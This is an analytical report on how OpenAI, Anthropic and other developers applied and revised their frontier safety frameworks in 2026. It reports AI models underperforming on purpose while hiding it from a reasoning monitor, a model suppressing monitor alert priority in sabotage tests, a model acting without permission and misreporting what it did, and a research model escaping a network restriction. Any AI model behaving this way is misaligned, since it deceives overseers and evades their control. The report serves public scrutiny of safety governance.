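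The British team also did not have time to finish testing how Astra's new abilities would affect monitors when the model works as an agent, and it made no claim about whether the model could be monitored overall. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that the model might be Critical. A longer wait might have allowed testers to answer the question, although the framework did not require one.

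### Falling short of the threshold for AI research

OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached High in a third area, AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

In the most relevant test, models had to find 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78.05%, the equivalent of 32 bugs. OpenAI reported that this was below its threshold for High because the model still failed on some difficult problems, but a human engineer would also fail on some of them. The other tests measured performance on tasks such as speeding up the training of a small model. None of the five tests directly measured how much Astra helped researchers, which is what the definition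 is about.

OpenAI had little to gain from a lenient ruling on self-improvement. A High rating there requires only security controls that a High rating in cybersecurity also requires, and Astra was already above High in cybersecurity. The next ruling will be more difficult, because a Critical rating in self-improvement would again call for a halt in development.

Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a comparable threshold, for models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. It wrote sabotage risk reports so that it would not have to depend on a clear answer. These reports assess how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe by working against its developer from the inside, and the soundness of that assessment does not depend on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

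This approach removes some of the incentive to find that a model is just below a threshold. Anthropic's staff could spend their time on what the model might do instead of debating whether it resembled a junior researcher. But a company with a threshold at least knows when it must act. Under an overall risk assessment, executives decide how much risk is too much, and they can do so after reading the report.

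A model could also fall short of a threshold by deliberately doing badly on a test, which would make it appear less dangerous than it was. OpenAI investigated this by telling Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

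OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra deliberately underperforming if the model tried to hide it. OpenAI did not report that Astra had done so unprompted, and merely telling Astra about the monitor did not make it hide its underperformance. Still, under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to use tests that overcome deliberate underperformance or assume a cautious upper limit on capability. Counting refusals as correct provides such a limit for questions a model declines to answer, but not for those it deliberately answers wrongly.

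### New models with the previous safeguards

On 22 September OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High in biology and cybersecurity, the same levels as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, and gave them the same safeguards. This is the clearest example in this period of a company finding its existing safeguards sufficient.

It was also fairly easy to defend, because the danger levels had not changed and the new models were harder to trick. In one set of attacks on biology safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the requests, while GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8% and GPT-6 Luna 73.8%. Those figures are for the models without the filters that protect them in use. They exaggerate the improvement because, as with Astra, the attacks were designed to defeat the older models.

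However, OpenAI had some reason to reassess its safeguards. GPT-6 Sol was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and in sabotage tests it sometimes kept OpenAI's monitor from giving an alert the priority that would page the security team. The danger level alone does not capture such changes, so a company that reuses its safeguards whenever a model stays at the same level could fail to notice that they work less well.

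### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting what it had done.

In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went ahead without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than the earlier model on two safety evaluations, which the article does not name. Mint adds that the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

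This was the clearest case of a company holding back a model that fell short. The decision also had downsides for OpenAI. It lost a stronger product that was about to appear in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and the news came out a day before its annual developer conference.

It is much less clear that the Preparedness Framework caused the decision. Reports of the decision do not mention a capability threshold. The framework requires safeguards against a Critical model acting on its own and lists reliable instruction-following as one possible safeguard, so a failure of this kind could have counted as a failure under the plan. But Jain's "bar" might equally have been a separate rule for releases. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution, since customers won't want an assistant that misreports its work. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so the company had a strong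 product to offer in the meantime.

OpenAI cancelled only this version. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI intends to put the underlying model through more reinforcement learning and use it for later members of the GPT-6 family. That is a sensible way to repair a model. If OpenAI repeats the two failed evaluations on a later release and publishes the results, they will show whether it fixed the problems.

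### Eleven days without training

OpenAI stopped work on other models at about the same time. On 20 September a research model in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got past a network restriction and reached the internet. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had taken further precautions.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out how the company contains and monitors models from training to release. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised the policy in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* and gave the length of the halt as 11 days. OpenAI now requires safety cases with stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and accepts that this will slow its releases.

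The episode tested the safeguards from August, with mixed results. Mint reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. If the alert had top priority, staff had 30 minutes to show that it was false or stop the activity, and they missed that deadline. OpenAI then built a system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. People still have to give the order, and they may have caused the delay in September.

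OpenAI called this halt because a safeguard had failed in practice, not because of a capability threshold, and it responded with a better safeguard. The same was true of the two-week pause in the summer. Both interruptions suggest that a visible failure can prompt at least as strong a response from a company as a written plan can, although a plan is supposed to work before the failure happens.

### Seven rulings by one company

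The table lists OpenAI's decisions about particular models. It leaves out the two general pauses, which followed failures of containment.

| Model and area | Before the decision took effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology | OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards and security | Strengthen, then judge the requirement met |
| GPT-6 Astra, High in biology | OpenAI improved refusals and kept its other safeguards | Strengthen, then judge the requirement met |
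| GPT-6 Astra, below Critical in biology | OpenAI replaced two tests and added a third | Judge that the model never reached the threshold |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI paused some work, added monitoring and restricted access | Strengthen, hold back in part, then judge the requirement met |
| GPT-6 Astra, below High in AI self-improvement | OpenAI compared test results with its threshold | Judge that the model never reached the threshold |
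| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, High in biology and cybersecurity | OpenAI reused the safeguards of GPT-5.6 | Judge the requirement met |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, failed internal tests | OpenAI cancelled the release | Hold the model back |

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in three of the seven cases, and in one of those three it also restricted access. It held back one model entirely, relied on existing safeguards once, and twice found that a model was below a threshold. As far as its public documents show, it did not rewrite a requirement to allow any of these releases, although it announced in August that it would revise the framework.

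Four of the seven rulings ended with OpenAI declaring its safeguards sufficient, but in three of those four the company had improved them first. The rulings don't establish that the improvements were large enough, because OpenAI also chose the standard for judging them.

These numbers are not enough to estimate how often AI companies hold models back. Even if the seven cases were a random sample, two cases of full or partial restraint would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%. The sample is not random, because four of the cases concern the launch of a single model. OpenAI reported all four in the same system card, so a cautious mood at the company that summer could have influenced all of them. The totals would also change if the ruling on GPT-6 Sol and Luna were counted as two cases instead of one.

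OpenAI also supplied most of the evidence. It chose which tests to describe, and a decision that embarrassed it might never have become public. Any model the company quietly delayed, or disputed ruling staff settled in private, would be missing from the table. All seven decisions came from one company in a period when its safety failures were attracting unusual attention, so they give little indication of how Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta would act at their own thresholds.

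## Changing the plan and telling readers what changed

OpenAI judged Astra under a framework it had last revised in April 2025. Anthropic instead rewrote its framework before its models reached the next thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, kept the company's existing safeguards but removed or loosened most of what Anthropic had promised to do about more capable models.

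### What version 3.0 removed and kept

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of a dangerous model without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Higher safety levels | Requirements for two levels above current models, though Anthropic never clearly defined ASL-4 | Plans for the next level only, without a fixed list of controls |
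| Theft of model weights by states | Part of the future ASL-4 standard | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI research | One threshold for models that can do an entry-level researcher's job, and a higher one for dramatic acceleration | Only the higher threshold |
| Help for novices with chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own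 protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

Neither promise covers a model whose only danger is that it could help people make weapons. One example is a model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen but could not speed up AI research. For such a model, Anthropic has promised to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of topics and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats early. It recommends that developers go further and make a strong argument that the model will not make even well-resourced attackers much more likely to cause a catastrophe. But the policy would not require Anthropic to wait if it could not make that argument itself.

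The security recommendation refers to a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which Security Level 4 would protect model weights against theft by states. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic also recommends protection against malicious insiders with the most access, including the chief executive. That is far stricter than its own ASL-3 standard, which since May 2025 has not required protection against most insiders who can reach the weights.

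The lower AI research threshold had required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case", which would identify the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how the company had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, though it found the possibility hard to rule out. It removed the threshold two weeks later. By then it was writing sabotage risk reports about its strongest models, and version 3.0 added sabotage to the dangers that every Risk Report must cover, so Anthropic still does much of the same analysis. But as Williams and Freund point out, it no longer promises to produce an affirmative case.

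Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It promised to keep filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with its bug bounties, access rules and security controls. However, the previous version of its policy set out what Anthropic would do if ASL-3 protections were missing, including deleting the model weights as a last resort. Version 3.0 has no such rule, and Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even the commitments it retained.

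### Three reasons for one decision

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic accepted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

It also argued that the thresholds had proved ambiguous, as its inconclusive biology tests showed, and that no company could meet some of the requirements alone. According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky claims that the highest levels of security, such as RAND's Security Level 5, are not currently possible.

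These two arguments justify less than they seem to. A company can treat an unclear result as a positive one, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A company can also comply with a rule against building a model without certain safeguards by not building the model, so the rule is impossible to follow only if the company has already decided to go ahead. Both arguments therefore depend on the competition argument that a pause by one company would do more harm than good.

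That claim predates 2026. METR had proposed an escape clause for the same problem in 2023, and every version of Anthropic's policy had contained one. Since 2023, Anthropic had learned how much work ASL-3 took and how slowly governments would act. This makes a pause by one company look more expensive and less likely to lead to regulation, but it doesn't show what competitors would do if the leading safety-minded company stopped.

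### Pause, use the escape clause, or drop the promise

Williams and Freund reduce Anthropic's choice to three options. It could keep the promise and pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, which it believes would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the promise and invoke the escape clause later, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They prefer the third option, although their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative.

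They expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a release without adequate safeguards would previously have caused a scandal. They expect less of a reaction if Anthropic concludes in a Risk Report that the risk is unacceptable but defends the release anyway. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the company thought the danger was serious. They were less worried than other critics because they had never thought a pause likely.

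Habryka objects partly to how Anthropic behaved before 2026, when its policy did not make clear how far the promise to pause depended on competitors. Version 3.0 makes this clear, and Karnofsky conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the earlier texts could easily give the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". On this point the third option gives Habryka much of what he asked for, although it came two and a half years late.

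But his complaint about revisions also applies to the new promises, since the board can still amend them. Karnofsky says the rewrite took a year, which suggests that the core of the policy has some protection from revision. The details have less, because Anthropic published four more versions in the next five months.

Mowshowitz's objection, that a company should be held accountable for a promise it was always going to break, is harder to answer. Williams and Freund compare the options by their consequences, and by that measure honesty is clearly better. But their comparison leaves out what other companies learn if a candid explanation is enough to excuse a broken promise. Williams and Freund do worry about a version of this, in which competitors use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding Risk Reports in return. Karnofsky wants readers to judge each revision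 on its merits. Readers can do that and still trust the company's next promise less, which would be a fair way to hold it accountable.

The list of options is also too short. Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise, for example to delay any model that it found, in its own Risk Report, to be adding a large risk of catastrophe. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding promises it could have made regardless of competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. It could also have waited, since the situation it feared had not arisen, though its staff would have remained under the pressure Karnofsky described to find that models had not reached the next threshold. The case for the third option shows that dropping a promise openly is better than quietly evading it, but not that Anthropic had to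 drop as much as it did.

### Four more versions by July

In April, Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic might pause in circumstances the policy does not cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in such cases to make its models safer. This adds no obligation, since any company is free to pause. Version 3.2 strengthened outside review by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request reviews and requiring its approval for the choice of reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust on that choice.

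Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Now the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace the scarce experts such a project would need, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. The first change lowers the threshold and the second raises it, and which matters more depends on the model. In its summary, Anthropic said only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern", without telling readers that the threshold had moved in two directions.

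Anthropic changed the threshold for automated AI research twice. After version 3.0, readers pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could mean that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) uses the first meaning. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI was plausibly making capabilities improve twice as fast as they otherwise would.

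The July version made the threshold harder to cross by the second route. Under version 3.1, the threshold could be crossed if AI tools doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would be without them. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. Anthropic measures progress by "effective scaleup", which combines growth in computing power with gains in efficiency. Doubling the rate means achieving two years' growth in one, so doubling a rate of ninefold a year gives 81-fold. Suppose that progress had been ninefold a year in the past, and that scarce chips would now reduce it to threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. Two years at threefold also make ninefold, so the tools have doubled the rate, and the threshold could be crossed under version 3.1. It is not crossed under version 3.4, because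 that would take 81-fold growth.

Anthropic described this case in its changelog. It argued that if other factors keep slowing progress while AI speeds it up, the trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway improvement. That reason is coherent, but the change also means that AI could do a large part of the work at Anthropic without triggering the threshold, as long as overall progress looked normal.

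Version 3.4 also dropped the requirement that all staff with regular clearance receive the complete Risk Report. At least 200 employees must now receive it, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. In exchange, it must now disclose each redaction in the public version.

### Counting the changes that companies leave out

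Anthropic gave a long explanation of its decision about pausing, but rewriting a framework changes many promises at once. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much readers can learn about a revision from the company's own account of it. He collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the changelogs, announcements and marked-up copies the companies had published. Seven developers had revised their frameworks at least once, and Zhu traced twelve of their nineteen revisions.

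Zhu studied commitments, which are statements that a company will, or at least may, do something. He matched each commitment with its counterpart in the next version and noted whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. He also listed new commitments, which brought the total to 710. A change is "material" if it goes beyond wording and affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a result.

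Zhu then compared each material change with the company's account. Meta's changelog stated that the consequence of a "high" risk rating had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so he counts that change as announced. Microsoft doubled the interval between discussions of its framework from six months to twelve, and its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence". He counts this change as partially announced because the changelog did not say that the interval got longer. A change is silent if the account does not point to it at all.

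Zhu found 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and left out 27. The share of silent changes is 67% (58 of 86) under the strict measure, which counts partial announcements as silent, and 31% (27 of 86) under the lenient one.

Anthropic's account of this revision ran to 14,274 words, by far the longest in the study, but it still omitted some changes. Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than ASL-2, and the account never identified this change. Anthropic also weakened its plans for independent security audits and moved them to a separate compliance document, which the account did not connect with those plans. Zhu was fairly generous elsewhere, counting the removal of a promise to delete model weights as announced because Anthropic had written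 in general terms that it was adopting more realistic commitments.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so they have no rate. The other eight revisions compare as follows.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
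| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Of the 392 material changes in these eight revisions, 252 (64%) were silent under the strict measure and 118 (30%) under the lenient one. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them.

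The 75% figure can easily mislead because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as improvements, just under half of all material changes were for the worse. But adding a promise to publish a summary doesn't make up for dropping a promise to halt training, so we can't tell just by counting changes whether the frameworks as a whole got weaker. The 75% also includes changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. Without those, the figure is 70%.

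### Did companies hide the bad news?

Companies were less likely to tell readers which way a commitment had changed when they had weakened it. They left out the direction for 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones (the strict measure of silence). They mentioned the affected topic about equally often in both cases, leaving it out for 33% of weakened commitments and 30% of strengthened ones (the lenient measure).

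Zhu considers two explanations. One is that people who write a changelog record the changes they set out to make and may not notice every promise that changed with them. That would explain many omissions, but not why the writers report good news more often than bad. The other is that organisations describe what they add more readily than what they loosen. He does not infer that anyone meant to deceive, since the writers may be enthusiastic about the new parts.

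The evidence for the gap is moderate. The gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, seven or more would show it about 3.5% of the time. But some of the comparisons use very few cases. For example, OpenAI strengthened only two commitments, and Anthropic's version 3.0 strengthened only four.

The study's most serious weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of its author, Zhu. Zhu wrote the coding rules, a version of Claude applied them first, and Zhu settled the doubtful cases. Other runs and other versions of Claude then checked the coding. When two of them coded a sample of fifty commitments, they agreed well with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its direction. But agreement on whether the company had announced the change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Every coder except Zhu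 was also a version of Claude, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied. Nothing in the results suggests that this favoured Anthropic, but only human coders could rule it out.

The lenient rate depends heavily on these judgements. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate also depends on how finely one divides a document, and it falls to 49% if all the changes in one section count as a single change. Nobody has applied the measure to other regulated industries, so we don't know whether AI companies are unusually bad at this.

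Anthropic published marked-up copies, known as redlines, for five of its policy's eight revisions (the paper says seven, but nine versions make eight revisions). Zhu traced the changes from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the accompanying prose missed one and left the direction of another unclear. The unclear change concerned internal criticism of Risk Reports. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised comments from "separate internal reviewers"; by version 3.4, it would "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, the largest revision since it began publishing redlines.

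### Promises that lost their edges

SaferAI had already listed changes between versions for two companies, and Zhu used some of them to calibrate his coding. The best-known change is to Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research. The 2025 text applied the threshold to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The next version removed the figure and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

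The shorter change in the sentence may matter more than the removal of the figure, which has attracted the most attention. The figure was only an example, and under Zhu's own rules removing an example need not be material. The shorter change means the threshold now covers a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress, rather than one that can. A company with a model capable of doubling its research speed could truthfully state that the model had not reached the threshold, because nobody had used it that way yet.

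Google DeepMind made other commitments vaguer in the same revision. It changed a commitment that it "will" update safety cases through red-teaming to one that it "may" update them if it considers this necessary. It also replaced three named councils with an unspecified "appropriate governance function". Its next revision was much better, strengthening ten commitments and weakening six, but it fully announced eight of the strengthened commitments and none of the weakened ones.

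OpenAI's 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework dropped a promise to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models. A clause on third-party evaluation remains, which OpenAI can apply at its discretion. None of the twelve items in the changelog mentions this difference, or a new footnote under which smaller or modified copies of a model below the High level will ordinarily need no extra safeguards. But OpenAI did announce some changes that critics were bound to dislike. It listed its new escape clause and explained that it would handle the risk of AI persuasion outside the framework, through other policies and investigations of misuse.

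xAI gave readers nothing to compare. In 2025 it weakened a promise that outsiders would red-team its safeguards. In June 2026 it removed one of the few numerical limits in any framework, which allowed release only if a model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The replacement is a general statement that xAI decides whether each risk is acceptable. A limit that tolerated dishonesty in 49% of cases was no great protection, so users lost little. Outsiders lost the ability to catch xAI breaking it.

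One of Zhu's examples of a silent weakening concerns the dispute about pausing. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if the required safeguards were not ready, while the second, in October 2024, had it "act promptly to reduce interim risk" instead. Zhu's label is a little harsh, because as late as version 2.2 Anthropic would still have had to pause some training if it lacked ASL-3 security. But Anthropic said in the changelog that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anyone who relied on the changelog, including employees, would have thought the original promise was intact, which may help explain why so many people were surprised in 2026.

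### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the plan on 18 August, eleven days after OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in a document, much of which dated from 2023. The company intended to strengthen monitoring and introduce safeguards earlier in development, and said that the break-in at Hugging Face was not the only reason for the rewrite.

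OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by late 2026. The newest one that can be found is still *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (OpenAI, 2025), dated 15 April 2025. Two other documents are easy to confuse with the new version. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In October, it updated its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). OpenAI's November account of how it contains and monitors models in training addresses some of the topics it promised in August to cover.

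One benefit of the delay was that OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September under its 2025 thresholds, which it had chosen before it saw the result. The new version will need a closer reading, because OpenAI now knows how Astra and its successors perform and can predict which wording would put the next model above or below a threshold.

### Telling a justified revision from a lower bar

Readers can look at a revision's timing, the evidence for it, what replaces the old safeguard and how clearly the company describes the change, even though the company's motives are hidden from them.

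The timing of a change is the easiest thing to check. A change is most suspicious when the company already knows which wording would let it proceed. Anthropic narrowed its rule on insiders eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, and dropped the lower AI research threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out having crossed that threshold. But it dropped its promise to pause before any model had forced it to choose whether to keep that promise. Suspicious timing alone does not prove much, since companies also learn the most about a threshold when a model gets close to it. A change is less suspicious if the company still judges the current model under the old text, as OpenAI did with Astra.

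A company should also be able to name something it has learned since making the promise. The laboratory trial with novices would be a good reason to rewrite a biology threshold that relied on exam-style questions, because success on such questions turned out to be a poor guide to what beginners can do. Competition is a weaker reason, since companies already knew about it in 2023. Anthropic's July change to the AI research threshold falls in between. It rests on an argument rather than new data, but the argument is specific enough for readers to test with numbers. Google DeepMind dropped the "2x" without giving a reason.

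When a company changes its plan, safety depends most on whether the replacement works against the same danger. Meta replaced a ban on releasing high-risk models with a requirement to show that its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level, which could protect people equally well if Meta applies it strictly. Anthropic removed insider threats from its security standard without adding a replacement. For theft by states, it substituted research projects on better security, which it had launched by April 2026. These projects may eventually produce a defence, but until they do, a state trying to steal model weights faces the same obstacles as before.

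A clearly disclosed change can still be a bad one, but disclosure lets critics respond sooner. Because Anthropic announced its insider rule in a changelog, Greenblatt could raise sound objections within days. When a company leaves a change out of its changelog, critics may find it months later or never, and they judge the company's conduct against the new text.

By these tests, Anthropic's decision to drop the pause was well timed, and the company disclosed it well, though it did not do the same for the many smaller changes it made alongside it. The evidence for the decision is mixed. The replacement is the weakest part, because Anthropic can use a Risk Report to inform the public that a model is dangerous, but the report doesn't prevent the company from building that model, as the old promise was supposed to.

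## Ways to make a shortfall harder to explain away

A company can drop a promise openly, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. It can also, without amending anything, decide that weak safeguards meet the plan or that the model never reached the threshold. Researchers and companies have proposed several rules that would make these moves harder, and companies have tried some of them.

### Pairing a danger score with a safeguard score

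A company can more easily decide that it has met a vague requirement than a precise one. Campos and colleagues propose that companies set two measurable thresholds for each danger, one for the model and one for its safeguards. The first could be based on how much the model improves novices' results in a laboratory, and the second on how many attackers the safeguards stop. If the model reaches its threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs.

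The match depends on how much risk the company accepts. Suppose it accepts a 0.1% chance per year that its model causes a catastrophe, and estimates that the chance would be 2% without safeguards. The safeguards must then stop at least 95% of the attackers who would otherwise succeed, because 0.1 is 5% of 2. If the next model would pose a 10% risk without safeguards, they must stop at least 99%. These figures are invented, but they show why the company would have to improve its old safeguards or publicly accept more risk.

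The safeguard score should measure the share of attackers who are stopped rather than the share of requests that are blocked. If a filter has a 95% chance of blocking each dangerous request, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one answer.

High scores also take a lot of testing to establish. To show with 95% confidence that its safeguards stop at least 95% of attackers, a company must run 59 realistic attacks without a single success. To show that they stop at least 99%, it must run 299.

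The estimate of the risk without safeguards is the weakest part. The trial with 153 novices left it unclear whether AI helped them, so a company could choose a low estimate and set itself a target that is easy to meet. But if it published the estimate before testing its safeguards, critics could challenge the estimate before anyone knew whether the safeguards would pass.

OpenAI's standard for Astra shows how a vague clause could become testable. It required safeguards that could "rapidly detect and contain" attacks the model starts on its own initiative. A stricter version might read:

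> Staff will stop an attack within 30 minutes of the model's first forbidden action. In the two months before release, an outside team will stage 59 attacks without warning. If staff miss the limit once, the company will fix the cause and restart the count.

OpenAI's staff would have missed this limit in September 2026, when they took more than two hours to stop a training run after an alert. Nobody could have argued about the meaning of "rapidly". The clause would be demanding, since it requires about one drill a day. Twenty drills would be easier to run, but even if staff passed them all, the company could only claim, with the same confidence, that they succeed at least 86% of the time. Staged attacks may also be easier to spot than real ones.

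### Goals that the company expects to reach

A company may abandon a requirement it cannot meet, even if the requirement is clear. Karnofsky says Anthropic's old requirements for future models came from abstract reasoning about what would make the risk low, and that he had assumed companies would object to anything unachievable. For the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic asked who would have to work on each goal, whether those people thought it was feasible, and when the company might regret committing to it. He compares this to running a 5K, where he gets a better time when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for a world record.

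The penalty for missing a goal is also milder. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews, whereas under the old policy the company might have had to stop training models.

Anthropic grades its own progress towards its goals and keeps their old wording online. Its *Previous goals* (2026) covers the goals the company has completed, changed or withdrawn.

| Goal | First target date | Result |
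|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic had started two by 2 April |
| Study how data retention affects safety | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, and Anthropic set no follow-up goal |
| Estimate what extreme security would require | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic recorded the goal as met on 8 July |
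| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal was the most testable. In February, Anthropic committed to building a method that would find at least as much as all its bug bounty participants combined. It later compared an automated system with the bounty on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty took weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself and had not published a detailed account by October, but it had chosen the comparison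 long before it knew the outcome. The result also means the filters had weaknesses that the human testers had not fully exploited.

Anthropic postponed the study of extreme security ten days before it was due, saying it wanted to put the resources into many smaller security improvements. This is a reasonable priority, and Karnofsky had worried that the old policy led the company to neglect such work. But early discussions had also made Anthropic doubt that it could isolate its networks within one or two years. When it graded the project in October, it acknowledged that it had not focused on the physical security measures in the original description.

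The constitution in the table describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. In July, the company relaxed its deadline for updating the public version. The deadline now runs from the deployment of a model trained on the new text instead of from the internal change. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had tested its arguments for Claude's good behaviour less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. Either the checks were unnecessary or they were bad at finding problems. Planting a few violations in the data would help to show which explanation is right.

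Anthropic retired this goal without replacing it, so its Roadmap no longer has a dated goal for alignment, the work of ensuring that models do not cause harm on their own. Some of the goals it met were also easy, such as starting some research projects and writing an internal report, which it had been "highly confident" it could do. More demanding goals are due in 2027, including comprehensive records of all critical AI development and a broad improvement in security.

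The Roadmap lets anyone compare a safety goal's original text and date with the result, which makes the goal harder to abandon quietly but not much harder to abandon openly.

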